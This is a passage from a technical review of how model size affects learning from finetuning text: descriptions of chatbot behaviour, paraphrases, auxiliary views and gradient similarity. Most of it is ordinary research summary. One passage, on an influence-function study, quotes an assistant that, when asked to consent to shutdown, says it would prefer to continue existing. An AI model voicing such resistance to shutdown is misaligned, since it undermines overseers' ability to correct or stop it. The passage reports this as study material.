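| Gives the opposite of an adjective | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Gives a country's calling code | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Says whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Picks out the name in a text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
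| Answers in German | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 10% | 14% | 29% | 37% |

The average rises with each increase in size, but the two smallest models did almost nothing except repeat Quokka's sentence, which was in the descriptions. Without Quokka, they average about 2%, the same as an untrained model, while the two larger models average about 18% and 25%. Most of the improvement came between 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The next step, a 26-fold increase in size, added only eight points.

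Berglund and colleagues also report an improvement with size for the LLaMA family, but it is very small. The individual scores average about 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 23% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Excluding Quokka, the larger model's average is slightly lower than the smaller one's.

The GPT-3 result is more robust. Accuracy rose with every increase in model size for five of the seven prompt formats tested, and the pattern also appeared with a different set of tasks. But the wording of the prompt could matter as much as a large increase in size. The largest model's average accuracy ranged from 5% to 42% depending on the format.

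### Recalling a description and following it

The small models did learn the descriptions. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether a model could state a chatbot's task in response to a prompt it hadn't trained on, and with enough data even the smallest models did this about as well as possible. They improved much less at following the descriptions. So the gap between the number of exposures needed to recall a description and the number needed to act on it is largest in small models, and a developer who checks a small model by asking it questions about its description could easily get a misleading result.

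Following a description was even harder when the model had to combine two documents. Some training texts stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others stated that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters had the best average score, 9%. GPT-3 models answered in German for most inputs with one prompt format, but scores on the other tasks were mostly close to zero.

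A description of an assistant can create the same problem. One document might say that the assistant follows a certain charter, and another that the charter forbids flattery. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters couldn't combine two invented facts learned in finetuning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one it knew from pretraining. The paper suggests this may be because models represent facts from pretraining and finetuning differently. If so, the developer should state the ban on flattery in the same document as the assistant's name, or refer to a charter the model already knows.

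Increasing model size seems to reduce this difficulty only slowly. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tested how well 41 models could combine facts they already knew without writing out their reasoning. Larger models did better in every family, but not by much. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points. The kind of fact mattered far more than size. GPT-4o succeeded in 84.5% of cases when a country linked the two facts and in 5.7% when a year did.

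### Separating skill from learning

A model can fail to reply as Aardvark because it doesn't apply the description, or because it doesn't know the calling code for Zimbabwe. Berglund and colleagues point out that only the first failure is evidence about learning from descriptions. To see how much the second contributed, they put the description in the prompt, along with examples of following other instructions. Small models did worse on this test too. Between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, accuracy rose by more points when the description was in the prompt than when the model had been trained on it.

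One way to separate the two is to divide what a model gains from training on a description by what it gains from reading it in the prompt. Let $A_0$ be a model's accuracy with no description at all, $A_{\text{prompt}}$ its accuracy with the description in the prompt, and $A_{\text{trained}}$ its accuracy after $n$ exposures in training. Then

$$R(N, n) = \frac{A_{\text{trained}}(N, n) - A_0(N)}{A_{\text{prompt}}(N) - A_0(N)}$$

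is the share of the possible gain that training achieves in a model with $N$ parameters.

Suppose a small and a large model both score 2% without the description. The small model scores 22% with the description in the prompt and 12% after training on it, while the large model scores 82% and 42%. The large model's score after training is 3.5 times as high, but $R$ is 0.5 for both. Its extra parameters improved its performance on the tasks but didn't help it learn from the description. If the large model had scored 66% after training, its $R$ would be 0.8, and size would have helped with learning too.

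The exposure threshold for acting should therefore be the smallest $n$ at which $R$, not accuracy, reaches a chosen level. A stricter version would count only the inputs that a model gets right with the description in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found no consistent ratio between the two accuracies across their models, and suggest repeating the comparison on much larger models with less noise. Their results show that larger models follow descriptions better, but not how much of the improvement comes from better learning.

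Another approach is to test a behavior that models of every size can already produce.

### A choice between two words

*Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) measured behavior by a choice between two words. It paired the descriptions with demonstrations of the opposite behavior, which made it harder for the descriptions to have an effect. In one experiment, the demonstrations showed an assistant that helped with broken objects but refused all medical questions. The descriptions said that it should answer questions about particular parts of the body that the demonstrations never mentioned. Replies that began with "Sure" counted as helping, and those that began with "Sorry" counted as refusing.

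They measured how far the descriptions shifted the log-odds of the two words. Odds compare two probabilities, so if "Sure" has a probability of 1% and "Sorry" 99%, the odds of "Sure" are 1 to 99. For a question $x$, the effect of the descriptions is

$$s \left( \log \frac{p_{\text{both}}(\text{Sure} \mid x)}{p_{\text{both}}(\text{Sorry} \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(\text{Sure} \mid x)}{p_{\text{demo}}(\text{Sorry} \mid x)} \right)$$

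where $p_{\text{both}}$ comes from a model trained on demonstrations and descriptions, and $p_{\text{demo}}$ from one trained only on the demonstrations. The sign $s$ is $+1$ if the descriptions call for helping and $-1$ if they call for refusing, so a positive effect is always a shift in the direction described. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a shift of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

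After training on 200 paraphrases of each description, Llama 2 7B Chat shifted by 0.58 nats on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. Meinke and Evans equate this to raising the chance of "Sure" from 1% to 3%. That seems to be a mistake, since 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.8 and would raise 1% only to 1.8%. Either way, the effect is real but tiny, and an accuracy score would not have shown it.

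Meinke and Evans compared model sizes by having models write short profiles of teachers from different countries, each starting with "Male" or "Female". In the demonstrations, about 80% of European teachers were men and about 80% of African teachers were women, or the reverse. The descriptions said, for example, that nearly all teachers in Italy are women, although Italy did not appear in the demonstrations. The effects, in nats, were as follows.

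| Test | GPT-3, 0.4 billion | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and prompt both name the country | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Prompt names the capital instead | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Descriptions name only cities in the country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
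| Descriptions avoid the words "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

In the main test, the descriptions shifted the largest GPT-3 model only 1.7 times as far as the smallest. If the demonstrations alone gave a 20% chance of "Female", the descriptions would raise it to about 25% in the smallest model and about 30% in the largest. In a model that fully followed the descriptions, it would rise to roughly 90%, a shift of 3.6 nats. When Meinke and Evans added further descriptions that agreed with the demonstrations, the trend with model size almost disappeared. The smallest model shifted by 0.61 nats and the largest by 0.64.

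The Llama 2 models responded more strongly than a GPT-3 model many times their size, and the smaller Llama 2 model responded more strongly than the larger one. Something other than size must explain this, perhaps the pretraining data or the finetuning settings.

The main test may understate the effect of size, because a model could pass it partly by associating the word "female" with the word "Italy". In the last row of the table, where the descriptions used only words such as "women" and "men", the effect almost vanished in the smallest GPT-3 model, but the largest kept two-thirds of it. So larger models may depend more on the meaning of a description and less on matching words. But the evidence is mixed, because there was no clear trend when the descriptions named only cities, and not every figure in the table is statistically significant.

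### Why the two studies differ

Berglund and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 10% to 37% over the same range of GPT-3 models in which Meinke and Evans found little change. The number of exposures probably doesn't explain the difference, since both studies used hundreds of paraphrases.

Differences in skill probably explain much of this. Every model can write "Male" or "Female", but only the larger ones seem able to give many calling codes. The test with teachers therefore comes closer to measuring learning alone, and its results suggest that learning from descriptions improves slowly with size.

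The scoring exaggerates the difference between small and large models. Suppose that training on a description raises the log-odds of the right reply by two nats in every model. The probability of that reply would rise from 1% to 7% in a small model that started at 1%, and from 20% to 65% in a large model that started at 20%. If a model passes only when the right reply is its most probable one, the small model fails and the large one passes, although the description had the same effect on both. Meinke and Evans measured the shift itself, so in this example they would have found no effect of size.

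The training data also included demonstrations that conflicted with the descriptions of teachers, but nothing that contradicted the descriptions of the chatbots. Larger models might learn more from both the descriptions of teachers and the demonstrations, and the two effects could partly cancel out. But models of every size reproduced the ratios in the demonstrations roughly equally well, so this probably isn't the main reason for the flat trend.

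For a developer, the effect of training on a description may depend on whether it conflicts with what the model has already learned. If an assistant has learned from earlier examples to flatter its users, a description of an assistant that doesn't flatter has to overcome those examples. Meinke and Evans's results suggest that a few hundred paraphrases may change the model's behavior only slightly in that case, even at 175 billion parameters. A description of a new behavior that conflicts with nothing should influence the model more easily.

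### Newer models

GPT-3 and the early LLaMA models are several generations old, and later comparisons mostly favor the larger model. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested the reverse problem, in which the model had to work out a description from examples rather than apply one. In one task, the model trained on the distances between real cities and a city identified only as "City 50337". It then had to say which city this was, or what people eat there, without seeing the distances again. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time.

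GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models, with the same training data and settings. On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage wasn't just a closer fit to the training examples. The researchers still call for more careful experiments, because the two models may differ in design and in how OpenAI finetunes them.

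Their study also shows that $R$ can exceed 1. GPT-3.5 did better after finetuning than with up to 200 training examples in its prompt, so performance with a prompt isn't always an upper limit on what training can achieve. Comparing prompting with finetuning makes more sense for a short description than for hundreds of data points.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots: Pangolin, which replies in German; one that gives wrong yes-or-no answers; and a new one called Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with vowels. They then put examples of a chatbot's replies in the prompt and asked the model for its own name. After at least one German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no replies. GPT-4o did not identify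 the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini did not identify any of the three.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues tested whether a description reduces the number of demonstrations a model needs. They trained the models on seven sets of 50 replies, each with a higher proportion of words beginning with vowels. GPT-4o reached 50% after four sets if it had already trained on the descriptions and after seven if it had not, so it needed about 150 fewer demonstrations with the descriptions. The descriptions made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini, which Imran and colleagues attribute to its smaller size.

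Small models can benefit from descriptions in this way, however. Berglund and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on their chatbot descriptions, then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The prompt asked how Pangolin would review a film. Positive reviews earned a small reward, and reviews in German earned a much larger one that the prompt didn't mention. After 500 updates, the model answered in German 88% of the time. A version trained on every description except Pangolin's never discovered the larger reward. Answering in German may be easier to learn than choosing words by their first letter.

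*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) is the most useful recent comparison for separating a model's skill at using information from its ability to learn it. Park, Zhang and Tanaka wrote 75 invented news items, such as the definition of a new arithmetic operation, and 375 multiple-choice questions about what followed from them. They tested six Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, with the news in the prompt and after finetuning. The two smallest models struggled even with the news in the prompt. The models with 3 billion parameters or more did well with the news in the prompt but poorly after finetuning on the news alone. In this case, larger models were better at reasoning about the news but not much better at learning it.

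The gap shrank when each model read the news, wrote its own questions and answers about it, and trained on those. Larger models then scored higher, and on mathematics and coding they came close to their accuracy with the news in the prompt. But larger models probably also wrote better training text, so Park and colleagues trained every model on every other model's text. Training succeeded only when both the writer and the learner were good enough, and a strong model could outperform the weaker one that wrote its training text. Size therefore helped even when the text was the same, although the smallest learners may have failed for the same reason they failed with the news in the prompt.

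### Fewer exposures, or just higher scores?

Most of these studies can't show that larger models need fewer exposures to act on a description, because they gave every model the same number of exposures and compared the final scores. This is true of Meinke and Evans, Treutlein and colleagues, and the main comparison by Berglund and colleagues. Imran and colleagues counted how many demonstrations a model needed, but always gave it the same number of descriptions.

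Treutlein and colleagues explicitly left the required number of examples to future work. In one of their tasks, any model would need at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence. A description has no such minimum, since a single sentence can state the behavior completely.

Berglund and colleagues provide some direct evidence. When they varied the amount of data, larger models needed less of it both to recall descriptions and to act on them. They also mixed the descriptions with ordinary web text. Accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the data. So in a short finetuning run, the number of exposures to a description seems to matter more than the description's share of the data.

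Exposures are hard to count, though, because the batch sizes differed. With GPT-3, Berglund and colleagues used a batch size of 8, so one pass over their 3,150 documents took nearly 400 updates. They give a batch size of 512 or 1,024 for the LLaMA models, so the same pass would take only four to seven updates. Each model trained on 300 paraphrases of every description, but a single LLaMA update would have averaged over dozens of them. We can therefore infer little from the two families' scores about how many exposures each needed.

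Park and colleagues come closest to showing how steeply the number of exposures falls as models grow. On the mathematics questions, models with at least 3 billion parameters reached similar accuracy with the same finetuning compute. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model with 32 billion parameters would have needed about a tenth as much training text as one with 3 billion. That would mean an exponent of about −1 for training text against model size, steeper than the −0.67 that fits the recitation thresholds of Xu and colleagues. But Park and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and each model in these runs trained on text it had written itself, so the larger models may have needed less text because theirs was better.

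## Do larger models gain more or less from varied restatement?

Larger models gain more from texts that explain the same information in another form, at least between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. It is less clear whether they gain more from plain paraphrases, because that depends on the batch size and on how often the text repeats.

Either result would have been plausible. A larger model might understand a sentence well enough to extract the fact from any wording, so that a paraphrase would teach it little more than another copy. Or it might be better at connecting different texts about the same thing, so that variety would help it more than it helps a small model. The gain from variety is

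$$V(N, n) = S_{\text{varied}}(N, n) - S_{\text{repeated}}(N, n)$$

where both scores come from a model with $N$ parameters after $n$ exposures. If larger models need less variety, $V$ falls as $N$ grows, and if they make better use of it, $V$ rises. But $V$ can also rise just because repetition does more damage to a larger model.

### Small models that could recite but not answer

The largest gain from variety comes from the very small models in *Physics of Language Models*, which had 124 million parameters each. Their accuracy rose from about 10% to 97% when they were trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person instead of one. The amount of training was the same, equivalent to about 540 biographies per person, so each of the five versions appeared about 108 times, while the single version appeared about 540 times.

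Allen-Zhu and Li also tested rewording and reordering separately. Five wordings with the facts in a fixed order gave 41% accuracy, while one wording with the sentences in five different orders gave 70%. To find out why order mattered so much, they trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state partway through a biography. With a single version per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it. The model had tied the employer to the whole preceding passage instead of to the person's name, which is all a question contains. With five reworded and shuffled versions, the classifier was almost always right as soon as the model had read the name.

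Even a larger model, with 682 million parameters, failed on most questions after 1,350 exposures to a single version of each biography.

These models had trained only on biographies with a rigid structure, which is very different from ordinary pretraining. Variety can also carry over from one subject to another. When some people had many varied biographies, accuracy rose for people who had only one. Allen-Zhu and Li got no such benefit when they replaced the varied biographies with general text from Wikipedia and books, so the varied examples had to resemble the new material. A model pretrained on the web might therefore need less variety for each new fact, but only if its pretraining included varied text similar to the new material.

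### Do paraphrases help a pretrained model?

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested paraphrases on three pretrained models with 7 billion parameters each. Ovadia and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions about US events that happened after the models' training data ended, then finetuned each model on Wikipedia passages about the events, with or without ten paraphrases of each passage.

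| Model | No finetuning | Original passages | With paraphrases | No finetuning, retrieved passages in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Every model did better when trained with paraphrases than with the original passages alone, but much worse than when it had the relevant text in its prompt. Ten paraphrases provide far more text to train on, so the improvement could come from the varied wording, the extra text, or both.

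Chang and colleagues controlled the number of exposures and found no lasting advantage for paraphrases. Each exact repetition raised the probability of the right answer more than a paraphrase did, even when the test sentence was itself reworded, but the gain from repetitions then faded faster. On test sentences that combined several statements, the middle checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model lost about 20% of its gain from repetitions with every tenfold increase in the number of later updates, compared with about 15% of its gain from paraphrases. By the end of the run, repetitions and paraphrases had led to similar improvement.

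### Four model sizes and 36 documents

Lee and colleagues varied model size and the kind of restatement. They trained OLMo 2 models with 1 billion, 7 billion, 13 billion and 32 billion parameters on 36 documents, split equally among computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They first checked that none of the documents appeared in the models' pretraining data.

Training lasted 100 updates, and every update included text about the documents. One group of models trained repeatedly on the originals. Another cycled through the originals and nine paraphrases. A third added auxiliary views to that cycle, with a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer entry in every batch. A fourth trained only on auxiliary views. In the main runs, every group trained on about 41 million tokens of document-related text, roughly 195 times the documents' combined length. At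 the default batch size of 256, this text made up almost 40% of each batch, and the rest was ordinary web text.

The tests included 6,435 incomplete sentences about facts stated in the documents and 430 that required an inference from them. Lee and colleagues also turned many of these into multiple-choice questions.

Auxiliary views only slightly helped the 1-billion-parameter model, but they improved both factual recall and inference in the 7-billion-parameter model. Their advantage grew with model size similarly in all three subject areas, so $V$ rises with $N$ for this kind of variety.

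The improvement in factual recall is surprising because the auxiliary views contained the exact answer phrase for only 33% of the factual test items, while the original texts contained it for 70%. The 32-billion-parameter model nevertheless scored highest on multiple-choice questions of both kinds when it trained only on auxiliary views. But models that never trained on the original text were worse at completing sentences close to its wording, so a developer who cares about exact wording has reason to keep some copies of the source in the mixture.

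The benefit doesn't seem to come from extra knowledge in the model that wrote the auxiliary views, since stronger models did not write more effective training text. The most effective text came from gpt-oss-20B, which scored lowest among the writing models on questions about the subject matter. Lee and colleagues also replaced the generated views with human-written ones from the web, and the benefit again grew with model size. That experiment covered only two documents, so it is weak evidence.

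The advantage of larger models is harder to see across model families. In five other models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, adding auxiliary views to paraphrases raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points on factual questions and by 0.3 to 5.9 points on inference questions. Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the five, gained only about 1.2 points on each type of question. Differences in pretraining can evidently outweigh a modest difference in size.

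The smallest model may have gained so little because it lacked the background knowledge that auxiliary views rely on. A blog post that explains a new training method by comparing it with an old one is useful only to a model that has already learned about the old one. On questions about the documents' prerequisites, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 44% and the 7-billion-parameter model 69%. Lee and colleagues did not test whether this gap explains the effect of size. They tried adding textbook chapters on the prerequisites, but these were not consistently better than the same number of tokens of additional paraphrases.

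Larger models may also store auxiliary views differently. In the 7-billion-parameter model, paraphrases changed the parameters more than repetitions did, but adding auxiliary views reduced the change and improved the scores. Lee and colleagues suggest that part of the parameter change encodes differences in wording, and that auxiliary views are encoded more generally. Auxiliary views also shifted the changes towards the middle and final layers, compared with repetitions. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no such pattern. These results are consistent with the scores, but a smaller parameter change doesn't by itself demonstrate better understanding.

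### Paraphrases as protection against overfitting

Lee and colleagues saw a sharp decline in their 7-billion-parameter model after about 20 repetitions in a smaller experiment with six documents and no auxiliary views. With nine paraphrases in rotation, the model kept improving until about 40 exposures.

By then the model had seen each of the ten versions only four times. If it had been overfitting only to exact wording, ten versions should have delayed the decline until about 200 exposures. The paraphrases may have been too similar, since the instructions for writing them were to keep headings, equations and technical terms. Or the model may have treated a new wording partly as a repetition, which researchers can examine by comparing the gradients that the two wordings produce.

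In small-batch training, paraphrases helped models with 7 billion parameters or more but slightly harmed the 1-billion-parameter model. This could mean larger models make better use of different wordings. But larger models memorize exact text from fewer exposures, so paraphrases may help them mainly by preventing overfitting.

The effect of batch size supports this explanation for the inference questions. A larger batch contains more ordinary text alongside the documents, which Lee and colleagues think also limits overfitting. As they increased the batch size, repetition became less harmful, and by a batch size of 256 it scored almost as well as paraphrasing, whose scores barely changed. On factual questions, repetition gained little from larger batches, so paraphrasing must have lost its advantage there for another reason. The researchers suggest that the extra ordinary text diluted the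 signal from the paraphrases.

They then resumed the original pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 1,024 and added the 36 documents for 100 updates. The multiple-choice scores were as follows.

| Text about the documents | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Repetitions | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
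| Paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

At this batch size, paraphrases were no more useful than repetitions, with a difference of about one correct answer on the 322 inference questions. Training only on auxiliary views gave about 28 more correct answers than repetitions. The run used only one model size, so it can't show whether larger models would have gained from paraphrases.

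In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) prevented overfitting without paraphrases. They masked random tokens in the input but still trained the model to predict the original text, so it rarely saw exactly the same input twice. Mistral 7B trained this way on documents about invented companies scored 26.8% on questions about them. With ordinary training on a paraphrased dataset nine times as large, it scored 22.4%. Some of the benefit of paraphrases seems to come from avoiding exact repetition. Paraphrases must also help in some other way, since combining them with masking worked best.

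### Does batch size reconcile the earlier studies?

Lee and colleagues argue that batch size explains why *Physics of Language Models* reported a large benefit from rewording and Chang and colleagues did not. Those studies used sequences of different lengths, so their batch sizes are easier to compare in tokens per update.

| Experiment | Tokens per update | Effect of paraphrases compared with repetitions |
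|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies, 124 million parameters | 49,000 | Large gain, especially with shuffled sentences |
| Six documents, 7 billion parameters and up | 260,000 | Gain |
| Six documents, 7 billion parameters and up | 1 million | Almost none on inference; worse factual recall at 7 and 13 billion |
| 36 documents, 7 billion parameters | 4.2 million | No consistent difference |
| Invented subjects, 7 billion parameters | 4.2 million | Less gain per exposure, similar final level |

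Batch size probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. The proposed mechanism is that a larger batch mixes in more ordinary text, but the models trained on invented biographies had no ordinary text to mix in, so a larger batch would only have contained more biographies. Those models also started from random parameters and trained on text about each person hundreds of times.

Chang and colleagues may have seen no benefit from paraphrases because they stopped at ten exposures, before repetition became harmful. In the six-document experiment, repetition was still helping after ten exposures, even at a batch size of 64.

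Model size doesn't explain the disagreement either. The biography models were about a tenth the size of the smallest OLMo 2 model, yet they gained enormously from rewording and shuffling, while the OLMo 2 model gained nothing from paraphrases. Whether a small model benefits seems to depend on what it has already trained on and whether the test requires it to recall a fact from a different starting point.

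### Thousands of restatements

Nine paraphrases is a small number compared with recent work on teaching models new documents. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on generated texts about 200 short Wikipedia passages. An earlier method, SEAL, uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the texts. It gave 58% accuracy with five texts per passage and 71% with 27. *SPA* instead used seven fixed prompts, which asked for texts such as case studies, discussions and explanations by a teacher. Accuracy was 87.7% with 22 million generated tokens and 91.3% with 120 million, which is 3,200 texts per passage, or about 4,000 times the length of the source.

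The same model scored 91.4% with the passages in its prompt, so training on them could hardly have done better. But the returns diminished quickly, as more than five times as much text raised accuracy by less than four points. Training on paraphrases alone reached 86.9% with 120 million tokens, so auxiliary views added only 4.4 points.

They made a much bigger difference in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2026). In active reading, a model reads a document, proposes ways to study it, such as making a timeline or writing a song, and then generates the study material. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words produced by each method and tested it on obscure facts from Wikipedia.

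| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Repetitions | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

Paraphrases stopped helping early, while Active Reading was still improving accuracy at 4 billion words. The questions and answers stated the tested facts slightly more often than the Active Reading texts did, so the amount of relevant information doesn't explain the difference. Lin and colleagues attribute it to variety, because Active Reading texts about the same document shared fewer phrases with one another. (The best version also knew what kind of test to expect, but a version without that knowledge scored 63.3%.)

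Paraphrases may have worked better in the *SPA* experiment because its passages were only about 150 tokens long. It is easy to restate every fact in such a passage thousands of times. A long article contains many more facts, and the test covered ones that models have rarely learned.

Ordinary text also seemed to help. At a higher learning rate, Lin and colleagues held the number of updates on the tested material at 5,000 while adding more ordinary text and restated Wikipedia articles. Accuracy first fell, then recovered, even though the tested material shrank from 80% of the training data to 2.5%. Ordinary text may have limited overfitting, but Lin and colleagues leave the cause open.

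Enough restatement can partly make up for fewer parameters. Lin and colleagues generated a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles, or about 170,000 tokens per article, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them four times along with ordinary text. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 17.1%. The Llama model remained well ahead on two tests of more common facts.

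### Above 32 billion parameters

The trend found by Lee and colleagues may not continue in much larger models. The shared learning rate, which was below the original rates of the two largest models, may have hidden part of the trend. In the 7-billion-parameter model, both paraphrases and auxiliary views had a larger advantage at higher learning rates.

Lin and colleagues had Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters each write a set of Active Reading texts, then trained both models on each set.

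| Writer of the texts | 8-billion-parameter learner | 70-billion-parameter learner |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 66.3% | 71.5% |
| 70 billion parameters | 62.3% | 77.1% |

The larger model scored higher than the smaller one after training on the same texts, by 5 points on one set and 15 on the other. This doesn't show that it gained more from variety, because there are no scores for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on repetitions or paraphrases. Its score before training is also uncertain. The paper lists 75.8% for the base 70-billion-parameter model, but that can't plausibly be its score before training, since a 405-billion-parameter model scored only 17.1% on the full SimpleQA test.

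Each learner did better with texts written by a model of its own size. Lin and colleagues suggest this may be because those texts match what the learner already knows, but the results don't show how each model learned to use its own style of text. The largest available model may therefore not write the best restatements for a smaller one.

All these experiments tested whether models could recall facts or draw inferences from them, not whether a model would behave as a document described. The best evidence that large models still need variety to learn behavior comes from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. It learned almost nothing from repeated descriptions of chatbots but could follow some of them after 300 paraphrases. This result doesn't show whether a smaller model would need more or less variety.

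## Does a larger model treat a paraphrase as a repetition?

A larger model does treat a paraphrase as a repetition to some extent. As models become more capable, training on a paraphrase becomes more like training on another copy, because the two texts push the parameters in more similar directions. But several large models learned things from paraphrases that they did not learn from copies. The similarity also doesn't establish how many exposures a larger model needs. It could mean that each paraphrase reinforces the fact, or that rewording the text is wasted effort.

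### Comparing the updates from two texts

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, measured this similarity for a range of models. They took 1,000 educational web pages, cut each to at most 2,000 tokens, and computed the gradient of the average loss on each page with respect to all of a model's parameters. They then altered each page and computed the gradient again. If $g(x)$ is the gradient for page $x$ and $x'$ is the altered version, their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) is

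$$\text{sim}(x, x') = \frac{g(x) \cdot g(x')}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(x')\|}$$

Kazdan and colleagues altered pages in six ways, all meant to preserve the meaning. They replaced about 5% of the characters at random, deleted about 5% of the words, capitalized every other letter, or used Google's software to translate the page into Chinese, French or German. For comparison, they also measured the similarity between pairs of unrelated English pages.

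In the weaker models, several altered versions were no more similar to the original than an unrelated English page, and some were less similar. Their gradients mostly reflected the text's language or its capital letters. In the more capable models, the altered versions were consistently more similar to the original than unrelated pages were.

The amount of training matters as well as model size. Kazdan and colleagues calculated how often an altered page scored higher than an unrelated one. Early in training, this happened about half the time, no better than chance, and the rate rose as training continued. Larger models in the same family reached any given rate after fewer updates. A small model trained for a long time could therefore be more sensitive to meaning than a larger one trained only briefly.

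None of the alterations was a paraphrase written by a language model. The closest was translation, which changes nearly all the words but keeps the content. If a capable model gets a similar update from a page and its Chinese translation, it probably gets a similar update from an English paraphrase too. But the experiment didn't include anything like a textbook chapter or a blog post about the same material, so it didn't test whether auxiliary views produce different updates.

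### From shared words to shared themes

An earlier study, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), found a similar change with size by estimating how a model's output would change if a given text were added to its training data. In one test output, an assistant that was asked to consent to being shut down replied that it would prefer to continue existing.

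For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the reply but were mostly unrelated to its meaning. One contained the word "existing" in an account of Anglican churches in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential texts shared few words with the reply but had a related theme. In one, from a science-fiction novel, a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. In another, a man is close to death in a desert.

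These texts differ much more than a sentence and its paraphrase do, so the large model evidently connected texts by more than their wording. But Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data. Their method also estimates the effect of small changes near the finished model's parameters, so it would probably miss larger reorganizations during training.

They also found that a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. So a paraphrase that reverses the order of a statement may do little to reinforce the original, even though a person would call the two equivalent. This may be related to a result in *Physics of Language Models*, where reordering the facts in invented biographies helped more than rewording them.

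### How many independent signals are in 100 restatements?

Kazdan and colleagues turn the similarity between updates into a count. They divide each gradient into a part common to all text, a part common to all texts with the same meaning, and a part specific to the individual text. They define $\rho$ as the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from the meaning, excluding the part common to all text. Two wordings of a statement act as unrelated texts in training if $\rho$ is 0 and as duplicates if it is 1.

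Now average the gradients of $n$ texts that express $K$ equally common meanings. If the texts were all independent, their differences would largely cancel and the average would have an expected squared length of $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the expected squared length of a single gradient without the common part. But any two texts have a $1/K$ chance of sharing a meaning, and two that do overlap by $\rho$, so less cancels. The expected squared length becomes

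$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\rho\,(n-1)}{K}\right)$$

This is the value for a smaller number of independent texts, which Kazdan and colleagues call the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

If all the texts restate one meaning, $K$ is 1, and the number of independent signals for two illustrative values of $\rho$ is as follows.

| Restatements of one meaning | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.8$ |
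|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.25 |

The count cannot exceed $K/\rho$, which is 10 in the first column and 1.25 in the second. Under this formula, restatements after the first few add almost no variety for a model that is highly sensitive to meaning.

The similarities from the gradient test include a part common to all text, which must be removed before they go into the formula. For example, if a reworded page had a similarity of 0.5 to the original and an unrelated page had 0.2, $\rho$ would be $(0.5 - 0.2)/(1 - 0.2)$, or about 0.38.

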